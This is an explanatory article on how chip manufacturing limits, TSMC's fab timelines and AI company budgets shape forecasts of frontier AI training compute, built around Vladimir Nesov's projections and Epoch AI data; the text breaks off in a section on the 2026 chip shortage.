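# Chip production limits and the date of the next large step in AI training compute

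## What is the forecast, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text and other data. This stage usually uses the largest share of the compute. Companies then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems.

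A training system is a large set of accelerators (chips for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), plus the network, buildings and power needed to use them all to pretrain one model in a single run. From 2022 to 2026, the FLOP/s of the largest training systems grew more than tenfold every two years. Better chips account for part of that growth, but most came from spending, which rose about sixfold with each new system. Spending cannot rise at that rate for long, and chip factories take years to build. When will the growth slow, and what could restart it?

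### The forecast

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, forecast the growth of pretraining compute in a short comment there. He probably wrote it around the turn of 2026, since the latest models he names are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. He was disagreeing with a suggestion that pretraining had no room left to grow. He estimated that the best models of late 2025 had perhaps 8 to 15 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, and that the models of 2028–2030 might have 900 times as much.

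He expects pretraining to slow down after that, unless a single AI company's yearly revenue reaches about a trillion dollars. He writes that this "might well happen", and it would pay for one more compute step like those of 2022–2024 and 2024–2026, a rise in FLOP/s of about 11 to 14 times for about six times the cost. But chipmakers would need a few years to expand before they could fill one system with chips of the same generation, "so maybe only by mid-2030s".

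Nesov offers no calculation for that date. He doesn't say how much factories produce, how long expanding their output takes or what year the expansion begins. The date is one analyst's informal estimate, which he qualifies with "maybe".

Nesov had already predicted a slowdown on financial grounds alone. In spring 2025, in *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) projected that a training system on the existing trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and judged that nobody would pay the larger sum unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, he argued, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55 times. The post barely mentions chip factories, but one reader warned in a reply that factory capacity would also run short around 2028, so continued investment would not be enough to keep the pace. Nesov's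 later comment combines the financial and manufacturing limits.

His newer figures point to an earlier date. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, expects a model of 2028 to take 2e28 FLOP of pretraining (a 2 followed by 28 zeros) and a model of 2031 to take 2.2e29, using chips of one generation that draw 11 gigawatts. That is an elevenfold rise in three years, about the size of a compute step. He bases these numbers on an estimate of the world's AI compute by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, and does not make them conditional on revenue. In autumn 2026, in his running series of short notes, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he described a similar slowing in the growth of model size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He expected size to grow tenfold in the two years to 2028, then tenfold again in the four years to 2032. Although parameters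 and compute are different measures, both forecasts put the next roughly tenfold increase after 2028 earlier than the mid-2030s.

He may have changed his mind, or he may mean a larger system when he refers to the mid-2030s. In another comment from early 2026, he matched annual revenue of $100 billion with training systems of 2 to 5 gigawatts, and annual revenue of $1 trillion with systems of 30 to 50 gigawatts. Fifty gigawatts is more than four times the figure he now gives for the 2031 model. The jump to 50 gigawatts is also much larger from 2 gigawatts than from 5, so his comments give only a rough size for the last step.

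### Its premises

Four premises hold the forecast up, and each can be right or wrong without the others.

Companies have built about the largest training systems they could pay for, and bigger budgets have led to bigger systems within a year or two.

Chip output cannot rise quickly. Even a company with a trillion dollars to spend has to buy AI chips from factories planned years earlier for a smaller market.

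Each system uses a single chip generation. A generation, such as Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell or Rubin, stays in volume production for about two years. If a system must use a single generation, a company has to build it from chips produced in that short period and cannot accumulate them over five or six years.

Investors have funded systems worth tens of billions of dollars before there was enough revenue to justify them. Nesov assumes that they will not do so for a system costing most of a trillion dollars, so a company would need the revenue first to pay for one.

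The premises about money and revenue determine whether the step happens, while those about chip output and the single generation determine when. The forecast can therefore fail in several largely independent ways. If a government or a group of investors paid in advance, the step could come without any trillion-dollar company. If engineers learned to train one model efficiently across several generations of chips, the usable supply would be larger and the step would come sooner. And if chipmakers expanded early because they expected the demand, part of Nesov's "few years" would already be over when the revenue arrived. This last possibility matters a good deal for the date, because Nesov leaves open whether the wait starts when the revenue arrives or when chipmakers first anticipate it.

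### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator is several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. One or more compute dies, each about as large as the manufacturing process allows, do the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around them hold the model's parameters and feed them to the compute dies. Nvidia's H100, of the Hopper generation, has one compute die and five HBM stacks, each eight memory dies high. A Blackwell package has two compute dies with four HBM stacks each.

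Chips are made on silicon discs called wafers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, builds up the circuits of the compute dies on a wafer layer by layer in a chip factory, or fab. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Memory makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix produce the memory dies on separate wafers in their own fabs and stack them into HBM. TSMC then joins compute dies and HBM into one unit in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

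*AI chip components documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, focuses on three of these inputs: TSMC's most advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. It estimates how much of each the four leading accelerator designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use per quarter. Two accelerators of similar speed can need quite different amounts of memory or packaging, so "chip output" is not a single quantity, and a count of finished chips would not show which input is scarce. The scarcest input limits how many accelerators can be made, so a new fab for logic wafers does not raise that number if memory is in short supply.

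The chip designers don't own TSMC's fabs. Nvidia designs its chips, orders wafers and packaging from TSMC and memory from the memory makers, and sells the finished chips to customers. Google has its TPUs made in much the same way, which it uses itself and supplies to others, including Anthropic.

The finished packages go onto boards, which go into racks. Nvidia's Blackwell rack holds 72 packages, or 144 compute dies, joined by links so fast that the rack acts almost as one machine. Engineers call a group of packages linked this way a scale-up domain. A data centre connects thousands of racks through a slower network and supplies them with power and cooling.

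AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic come at the end of this chain, and they often rent what they use. Nesov describes an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe provides the buildings, power equipment and cooling, while Oracle handles the servers and their network. OpenAI's revenue therefore reaches a fab only through several other companies, each of which must decide whether the demand will last. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the site of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that nobody can spend $2 trillion a year on AI infrastructure unless other firms produce $2 trillion worth of components that year. If they produce less, the extra money mostly bids up prices.

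### Why the unit is the gigawatt

People in the industry usually give the size of a large system as the power it draws, because the electricity supply limits a site and stays roughly fixed through several generations of hardware. Measuring by power also avoids confusion over what counts as a chip. Nvidia has used "GPU" for a package of two compute dies in Blackwell and for a single compute die in Rubin, so a chip count can be wrong by a factor of two.

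A gigawatt of compute is the amount of AI hardware that draws one gigawatt, not counting the cooling. How many operations per second it performs depends on the chip generation and the number format. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers (BF16) or less precise 8-bit numbers (FP8), and an H100 does twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16. On Rubin the ratio is 4.4, because Nvidia designed the chip around the shorter format. The table uses the figures in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

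| Chip generation | Compute dies per gigawatt | Peak FP8 FLOP/s per die | Peak FP8 FLOP/s per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | about 670,000 | 2e15 | 1.3e21 |
| Blackwell | 730,000–930,000 | 2.5e15 | 1.8e21–2.3e21 |
| Rubin | 580,000 | 8.75e15 | 5.1e21 |
| Feynman (Nesov's guess) | 450,000 | 1.4e16 | 6.3e21 |

A gigawatt of Rubin thus does more than twice the FP8 work of a gigawatt of Blackwell, with fewer dies. Nesov used to think the trend called for 5-gigawatt systems around 2028, but he concluded that 2 gigawatts of Rubin would be enough after seeing how far Nvidia had committed to FP8. The gain comes partly from less precise arithmetic, and it holds only if companies pretrain their largest models in FP8, which Nesov assumes.

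### The formula

Four quantities give the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that the system achieves on useful work. It is well below one because compute dies spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates the training compute of the 2024 systems, which xAI used for Grok 3 and OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. He assumes 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s in BF16, running at 40% utilisation for three and a half months. The chips have a combined peak of 1e20 FLOP/s, so 40% utilisation gives 4e19 FLOP/s. Over three and a half months, or about 9.1 million seconds, this comes to about 3.6e26 FLOP, which he rounds down to 3e26.

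The result depends on the assumptions. In his 2026 post, Nesov switches to FP8 and three months of training, and gets about 6e26 FLOP from the same 100,000 chips. Comparing a BF16 figure from one of his posts with an FP8 figure from the other can therefore suggest a doubling that never happened.

The formula also gives a rough count of the chips the next step would need. Nesov assigns 11 gigawatts to a model of 2031. At 450,000 dies per gigawatt, that is about 5 million compute dies of the Feynman generation, Nvidia's planned successor to Rubin. Running for three months at 1.4e16 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, they would produce his figure of 2.2e29 FLOP. Nesov had to guess the die's speed and power draw, so an error in either carries over to the result. A 30-gigawatt system would need about 13 million such dies, and a 50-gigawatt system more than 22 million.

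A reader of the 2025 post proposed calculating the same quantity from chip production, by multiplying the FLOP/s that a square millimetre of chip delivers by the number of square millimetres the world produces, the share of them used in one training run, and the length of the run in seconds. The reader estimated that AI was using only 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in early 2025, so AI chip production could grow for a while by taking capacity from other products. Once that capacity runs out, only new fabs can add more.

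Another participant objected that one company's share of world production is not very informative, because a company is limited by its budget. The objection holds while the share is small. It is weaker for a buyer with a trillion dollars a year who wants millions of dies of a single design within two years, because the factories may be unable to make that many at any price.

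## How large have the steps been, and why would they shrink?

Nesov based his forecast on three training systems spaced two years apart: OpenAI's A100 system for GPT-4 (A100s are the Nvidia chips that preceded Hopper), the H100 systems of 2024, and OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. In *Slowdown After 2028* he extended the series at the same pace.

| Year | Chips | FLOP/s | Cost of the system | Training compute of one model |
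|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2e18 | not given | 2e25 FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1e20 | $4–5 billion | 3e26 FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell packages | 1.1e21 | $22–28 billion | 4e27 FLOP |
| 2028 (projected) | not given | 1.5e22 | $140 billion | 5e28 FLOP |
| 2030 (projected) | not given | about 1.9e23 | $770 billion | about 6e29 FLOP |

The speeds are for BF16 arithmetic, and the costs cover the whole system, not only the chips. Nesov gave only the cost for 2030, so the other two figures in that row assume his growth rate continues for two more years.

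FLOP/s rose about 14-fold from 2022 to 2024 and 11-fold from 2024 to 2026. Nesov rounds the total to 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. Cost rose five- to sixfold in the later step, from about $4.5 billion to about $25 billion.

### The 2026 system as built

Nesov wrote the 2026 row in spring 2025, before most of the hardware existed, and it has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site had about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026, where one H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single H100. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, that makes 1.0e21 FLOP/s, within 10% of his figure. The site's cost, $31.2 billion, is above the range in the table but within the wider range of $22–35 billion he gave elsewhere. In May the site had only about half as many H100-equivalents, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the last increase, from 764,000,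 came on 1 November.

Colossus 2, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI site in Memphis, is larger still. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents in August and had cost $35.8 billion by then. Epoch AI now puts it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about a third more than Nesov expected a 2026 system to have. But SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so any one company may not have all of it for training.

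The largest single site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the record has risen nearly 15-fold in the little over two years since. Epoch AI describes the trend as a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. These figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company filings. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time, and an elevenfold rise would still be large after an error of that size.

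But an operator can divide a site among many jobs, and the largest training run on public record is far smaller than these sites allow. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5e26 FLOP, an eighth of what Nesov assigned to the 2026 system. Other companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it. Nesov now estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3e27 FLOP on hardware drawing 300 megawatts, and he doesn't expect models to use a gigawatt of Blackwell until 2027. So the hardware arrived roughly on schedule, but the models that use it come about a year later.

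### Spending and price-performance

The FLOP/s of a system is the money spent on it multiplied by the FLOP/s each dollar buys. The growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in FLOP/s = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Nesov estimated the second factor from two prices. An H100, together with its share of the network, buildings and power equipment, cost about $45,000 and delivered 1e15 FLOP/s. A Blackwell rack of 72 packages cost about $4 million on the same basis, or $55,000 per package, and each package delivered 2.5e15 FLOP/s. The price of 1e15 FLOP/s fell from $45,000 to $22,000 in two years, so the compute a dollar could buy grew 1.42 times a year. Spending grew 2.35 times a year over the same period.

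Those two factors multiply to 3.3 rather than 3.55 because they cover only 2024 to 2026, when FLOP/s rose elevenfold. The 3.55 figure is an average that includes the larger rise before 2024. With either figure, spending accounts for roughly 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

The 2026 sites suggest that higher spending accounts for even more of the growth in compute. Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about $32,000, compared with Nesov's figure of $45,000 for 2024, so price-performance improved only 1.2 times a year. This comparison is rough because the 2024 figure uses Nesov's accounting and the 2026 figures use Epoch AI's. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of a large dataset of such systems, supports a similar estimate. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5 times a year, while their hardware cost doubled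 every year, so price-performance improved about 1.26 times a year.

Chips alone have improved faster. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, after inflation. It barely changed until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. A rate measured over two or three years therefore depends a good deal on whether a new generation of chips arrives in that time. Nesov's 1.4 is in the upper half of a plausible range of about 1.2 to 1.5.

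Epoch AI also measures the compute of training runs directly. It finds that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, which is faster than the growth Nesov finds for systems. Longer runs explain most of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that companies have lengthened their runs by about 1.4 times a year, and 3.55 × 1.4 is 5.0. The two series cover different years, so the closeness of this match is partly coincidence. Nesov assumes that every run from 2024 onward lasts three and a half months, so his series excludes growth from longer runs. That growth is also temporary, because a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense.

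### Growth on a flat budget

Once an AI company can't raise its budget any further, its training compute grows only through better price-performance, and the growth rate falls from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year. Nesov calls this 3.7 times slower because he is comparing how long a given increase takes, which depends on the logarithms of the two rates. A twelvefold increase, the size of a typical compute step, takes more than seven years instead of two.

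The same arithmetic gives his most striking figure. From 2022 to 2028, the table has FLOP/s rising from 7.2e18 to 1.5e22, about 2,000-fold. To find how many years *n* an equal rise would take on a flat budget, solve

1.4ⁿ = 2,000, so n = ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 7.60 / 0.336 ≈ 22.6

Repeating growth that took six years would then take about 22 years, until 2050. The wait would be 19 years at Epoch AI's growth rate for chips, 1.49 times a year, and 33 years at the 1.26 times a year implied by *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

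One commenter on the post doubted that price-performance would keep improving. If spending on chips levels off, so does research spending by Nvidia and others, and hardware progress might slow. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, and defended 1.4 only as a concrete starting point to adjust from. He wrote that the number of transistors on a die has mostly stopped growing, but that the old trend seems to continue as a fall in the price of computation, and that it has always been hard to predict what would sustain it next. The commenter's worry seems reasonable for a slowdown that lasts twenty years. It matters less for the early 2030s, because chips take years to develop and those released then will still benefit from research funded during the boom.

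### The dispute over chip output and margins

The reader who proposed calculating compute from chip production estimated a milder slowdown, by a factor of 2.8 in Nesov's terms instead of 3.7. For the next few years, the reader assumed that FLOP/s per square millimetre of chip would grow 1.35 times a year, production of AI chips 1.65 times, and the share of those chips in one training run 1.5 times. Together these give growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's rate. Later the share would have to stop growing, and the reader expected production to grow 1.3 times a year and hardware performance 1.2 times, or 1.56 times together.

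The reader suspected that profit margins explained the disagreement between the two methods. Nesov's cost per FLOP/s includes Nvidia's profit on each chip, and Nvidia could charge high prices while customers competed for supply. Once investment slowed, sellers would have to cut their prices, and a fixed budget would buy more chips. Another reader made a similar point and thought that eliminating most of Nvidia's margin could reduce the cost of a data centre by 30–60%.

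Nesov answered with the price of an H100 system. Per chip, the server costs about $33,800, the network about $10,000, and land, buildings, cooling and power about $5,000, for a total of about $49,000. Even if 90% of the server's price were margin, removing it would cut the total by about 62%, so the same money would buy about two and a half times as much compute. Ordinary progress, which multiplies compute per dollar by 1.4 each year, produces the same gain in 2.8 years. Because the saving happens only once, it would shorten a wait of 22 years to a little under 20.

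Nesov added that an early fall in margins would sharpen the contrast between the fast and slow periods. Companies building a $140 billion system would spend the saving on more chips, so the extra compute would appear before 2029, during the fast period, leaving less to add in the slow one. Google already avoids much of Nvidia's margin by using its own TPUs. In a later comment, Nesov reduced his estimate of the saving further. He cited SemiAnalysis figures in which Nvidia's equipment makes up $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt, and estimated Nvidia's margin at about 25% of the total cost. Eliminating that margin would save less than a year.

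This reply rules out margins as an explanation, and the reader accepted that they could not account for the whole gap. The weaker assumption in the original calculation was that the largest budget would not change for two decades. Nesov tested this assumption against the dot-com boom. The largest telecoms projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. 25 years later, the biggest technology companies were each investing about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If annual AI budgets tripled from $140 billion by 2050, a system that took two years of investment would cost $840 billion.

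Such growth multiplies the yearly 1.4-fold gain from price-performance by about 1.1, for a combined rate of about 1.55 times a year. Nesov and the reader had reached nearly the same number from opposite starting points, and the expected date of the second 2,000-fold rise moved from 2050 to 2045. At this rate, a twelvefold rise would take just under six years. However, Nesov expected an uneven path, with many AI companies failing in the early 2030s and spending then recovering quickly from a lower level.

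### How the expectations for 2028–2030 changed

Nesov called the $140 billion system in the table only "borderline plausible", and explained in the comments why it might come late. He saw too little discussion of the 5-gigawatt sites that the trend required. He expected sites that large to serve a single company only in 2029–2031, and thought 2 gigawatts more likely for 2028. Such a company might then settle into spending $200 billion every two years, with $140 billion going to computing hardware and $60 billion to buildings, power and cooling.

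Later in 2025, OpenAI announced some 7 gigawatts of capacity over three years for more than $400 billion, but this did not change his mind. He argued that most of that capacity would serve users or run smaller experiments, and would not form one training system. By the turn of 2026, he expected 900 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2e28 FLOP, for 2028–2030, down from the 2,500 times implied by the 2025 post.

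His estimates later in 2026 are higher again. The last column compares each with his figure for GPT-4 in the same series, 2.1e25 FLOP.

| Year of the model | Power for pretraining | Hardware | Training compute (FP8) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | Hopper or Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3e27 FLOP | 60 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | Blackwell or Trainium 2 | 6e27 FLOP | 290 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2e28 FLOP | 950 |
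| 2029 | 5 GW | Rubin | 8e28 FLOP | 3,800 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | Rubin | 1e29 FLOP | 4,800 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | Feynman | 2.2e29 FLOP | 10,000 |

In this series, compute grows by a factor of nearly four each year until 2029, then by a factor of about 1.7. Growth still slows, a little later than in the original post, and the slower rate is close to the one he and his critic had settled on.

The totals are hard to compare because several assumptions changed. The 2025 table dates a system by when a company builds it, while the 2026 series dates a model by when it appears, so 100,000 H100s fall under 2024 in the table and 2025 in the series. Nesov also now assumes a slightly shorter run and starts from all the compute that an AI company controls, about 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, with roughly a third of it going to pretraining.

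The switch to FP8 matters most. Between the 2028 and 2029 models, compute rises fourfold while power rises only from 3 to 5 gigawatts. In BF16, Blackwell and Rubin provide nearly the same compute per gigawatt, so the same hardware change would less than double the compute. GPT-4's A100s had no FP8 mode, so the last column also compares less precise operations with more precise ones.

The 2030 model would get about 2.3e28 FLOP counted in BF16, or 1,100 times GPT-4's compute. That is less than half of what the 2025 post expected for a 2028 system. Nesov's expectations therefore fell when measured at equal precision, though the totals he gives went up. Which count is better depends on how well the largest models train with low-precision numbers. Early results are encouraging. One published method does most of a training run in a 4-bit format, switches to BF16 at the end, and matches the accuracy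 of a run done entirely in BF16. Nesov still considers it risky for a company's largest run to date.

### Sites and budgets after 2026

Construction plans support his doubts about 5 gigawatts in 2028. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, Epoch AI reports. OpenAI's planned site in nearby Shackelford County should have 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, while the 1.5e22 FLOP/s in Nesov's original table would require 15 million.

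On these plans, the largest single site grows about threefold from late 2026 to late 2028, compared with about twelvefold in the previous two years. Training compute could grow more than this for two reasons. First, Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a company that started at the end of 2026 could still finish in 2028. Second, companies could train one model across several sites. Nesov's estimate for 2028 seems to require this, since no site on the list has 3 gigawatts.

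The 1.4 assumes a flat budget, but budgets are still growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, both faster than the 2.35 in Nesov's split. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they don't translate directly into larger training systems.

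Some of this growth cannot continue even if the money lasts, because it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Other companies still use much of that compute, but Epoch AI expects the two companies' share to rise considerably within a few years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If chipmakers kept up that pace, a company that used a constant share of those chips for its largest system could make it about six times faster every two years, which is roughly half of an earlier compute step.

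## Why does it take years to expand the output of advanced chips?

TSMC makes the compute dies for nearly all leading accelerators, so the supply of AI hardware can't grow much faster than TSMC adds capacity. In April 2026, analysts asked its chief executive, C.C. Wei, how soon new fabs could end the shortage. He said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). On that timeline, a fab ordered today would reach full output in three to five years.

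Wei was partly answering a question about a would-be competitor, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But the record of past projects mostly supports what he said.

### From bare ground to the first wafer

A leading-edge fab needs a large, low-vibration site, very reliable electricity and roughly five million gallons of water a day. Companies also need permits for the building and for the many hazardous chemicals and gases it uses. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that permitting takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the law limits how long officials may spend on some applications.

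TSMC then builds in three phases. Contractors first put up the shell, meaning the foundations, steel frame and outer walls. Next they install the cleanroom (the dust-free hall that holds the machines) along with the power, cooling and process pipes. Finally, they connect each machine to its own supply of gas, chemicals, water and electricity.

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) looked at about 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020 and found an average of 682 days, a little under two years, between the start of construction and the start of production. From 2010 to 2020, the average was 642 days in Taiwan and 918 in the United States. These figures leave out permits and planning. They also include many fabs much simpler than TSMC's newest, and the four largest in Taiwan took 731 days on average.

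Setting up the machines takes up a large part of the schedule. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026, but it doesn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027, at least 18 months later. In that time it has to install the machines and run test wafers until the process works reliably.

A new process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, needs a longer period of testing. Before TSMC has fully proven a new process, it makes some customers' chips in what it calls risk production. For A14, a node still in development, it plans risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. This testing can overlap with construction, so it doesn't always lengthen the wait.

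### From the first wafer to full output

A fab that has started volume production still makes few good chips at first, because some dies on each wafer have defects. The share that work is called the yield, and engineers raise it over months by tracing defects to particular machines and steps. A simple model shows why this matters so much for AI chips. If defects fall at random on the wafer, then

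yield = e^(−D × A)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of about 90%, while an accelerator die of 8 square centimetres has a yield of about 45%. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty parts of a die and selling the rest. Even so, a fab that is good enough for phones may be a poor place to make accelerators.

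TSMC's N3 node, now used for most new accelerators, had a slow start. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), its first version had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it gave. Customers adopted N3 more widely only after TSMC released a simpler version that needs fewer of the most expensive printing steps.

Even a successful node is far from full capacity after its first year. TSMC began volume production of N2, the next node, at two sites in the fourth quarter of 2025, with good yields from the start. N2 brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, and TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

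Finally, a leading-edge wafer spends about three to five months in the fab, by the industry's rule of thumb, because it goes through many hundreds of steps. Packaging and testing take several more weeks. For example, the first wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 accelerator went into production in early 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expected the large rise in output in the second half of the year. This delay is much shorter than the time needed to build a fab, but it applies to every chip, including those from existing fabs.

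### Taiwan and Arizona

Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, estimates that a plant takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte attributes the difference to slower permits in the United States and to American crews not building around the clock.

TSMC's first Arizona fab fits that comparison. The company decided to build it in 2020, held a ceremony for the arrival of the first machines in December 2022, and reached volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. The process took around four years, about two of them after the first machines arrived. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that the project fell a year behind its original schedule and that Intel's and Samsung's American plants also missed theirs.

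In October 2024, the head of TSMC Arizona said that the fab's early yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC had already run the process for more than two years in Taiwan, so engineers had solved most of its problems before they copied it. They also note that most of the early chips from Arizona were small, about a square centimetre each, while the Taiwanese fab was making Nvidia dies about eight times larger. The result is better evidence of how well TSMC can copy a mature process than of how fast it could start a new one abroad.

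Distance from suppliers is another handicap. In Taiwan, TSMC can get almost anything it needs from a supplier within an hour, while its Arizona fab still depends on Asia for many materials. The Arizona fab buys its gases from an outside company, Linde, and an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab, ruining wafers worth millions of dollars. TSMC's first American venture, a fab in Washington State that it decided on in 1996, took four years to run normally.

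These problems should shrink as suppliers follow TSMC to Arizona and its crews gain experience. The second fab is already slightly ahead of schedule. For the next few years, though, plans that rely on American fabs should allow at least a year more than plans that rely on Taiwanese ones. TSMC gives its newest nodes priority for land in Taiwan anyway, because the engineers developing them have to work closely with its research teams.

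### Why TSMC builds late

Construction takes years, but the delay also includes the time TSMC takes to decide to build. The company has good reasons to wait until it is confident in the demand.

Most of a fab's costs are fixed. The shell accounts for 20–40% of the investment in a new fab, according to VerWey, and machines account for most of the rest. TSMC writes its machines off over about five years, whether or not it uses them:

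fixed cost per wafer = yearly fixed cost ÷ (yearly capacity × share of capacity in use)

For a hypothetical $20 billion fab with $14 billion of machines, writing off the machines would cost $2.8 billion a year. If orders filled only half the fab, that cost per wafer would be twice as high as at full capacity.

A fab is most profitable after its equipment has been fully written off. TSMC started making N3 chips in volume at the end of 2022, and an analyst noted on the April call that some of that equipment will be fully written off by 2027. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang replied that margins are generally very high from then on. On the same schedule, a fab that opens in 2028 would be most profitable after 2033. An AI company's demand for millions of dies for one giant training system therefore gives TSMC a reason to expand only if somebody will want the wafers afterwards.

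Each generation of fab also puts more money at risk. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said that N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14 will cost more still.

TSMC uses what it calls disciplined capacity planning to reduce the risk of building fabs for demand that never arrives. It starts working with customers at least two to three years before production, compares their orders with its own market forecast, and checks both with the cloud companies that buy the finished hardware. It has also sent staff to see whether American data centres and their power supplies are on schedule. Because of these checks, TSMC reacts late when demand jumps.

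The AI build-out began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues found that TSMC's capital expenditure (capex, the money it spends on fabs and other lasting assets) did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025. TSMC reported spending about $66 billion in 2021 and 2022 combined and about $60 billion in 2023 and 2024, so its investment fell slightly during the first two years of the boom.

The earlier peak had little to do with AI. In January 2022, TSMC announced plans to spend $40–44 billion that year, citing 5G phones and high-performance computing in the earnings call passage quoted in SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Throws Down a 40B 44B Gauntlet*. It spent less than planned. Caution was easier to defend then than it looks now, because the markets for other chips weakened and, by TSMC's account, only bottomed out in 2025, and even in that year AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of its revenue.

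TSMC also doesn't gain what its customers lose in a shortage. Chiam and colleagues write that Anthropic could have earned more in early 2026 with more compute, but TSMC would have had to pay for the extra fabs years earlier. TSMC calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic" and charges less than the market would bear, so part of the profit from scarcity goes to Nvidia and other sellers further along the supply chain.

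TSMC has the money to expand faster. It held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, about twice its capex for the year. In April, Huang said he expected revenue to keep growing faster than capex over the next several years. Capex was a third of revenue in 2025 and should be only slightly more than that in 2026. If TSMC keeps to roughly that ratio, its investment will follow its existing sales, and the trillion dollars a customer might earn in the future will affect that investment only to the extent that TSMC believes the forecast.

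The first signs of the boom appeared in late 2022, TSMC's investment passed its old peak in 2025, and the fabs it is adding for N3 should open in 2027 and 2028. The full response takes about five years, and roughly half of that passed before TSMC's investment exceeded its old peak. Nesov's "few years" is a fair estimate for building fabs and ramping up production, but it is too short if chipmakers wait for the revenue before they invest.

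### The shortage in 2026

The lack of new fabs became a serious problem when accelerator designers all moved at once to N3, a node that had until then mostly produced chips for phones and PCs. Nvidia made Blackwell on an improved version of N5, the node before N3, and makes Rubin on N3. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and much of AMD's range also use N3, as do the processors and network chips in AI racks.

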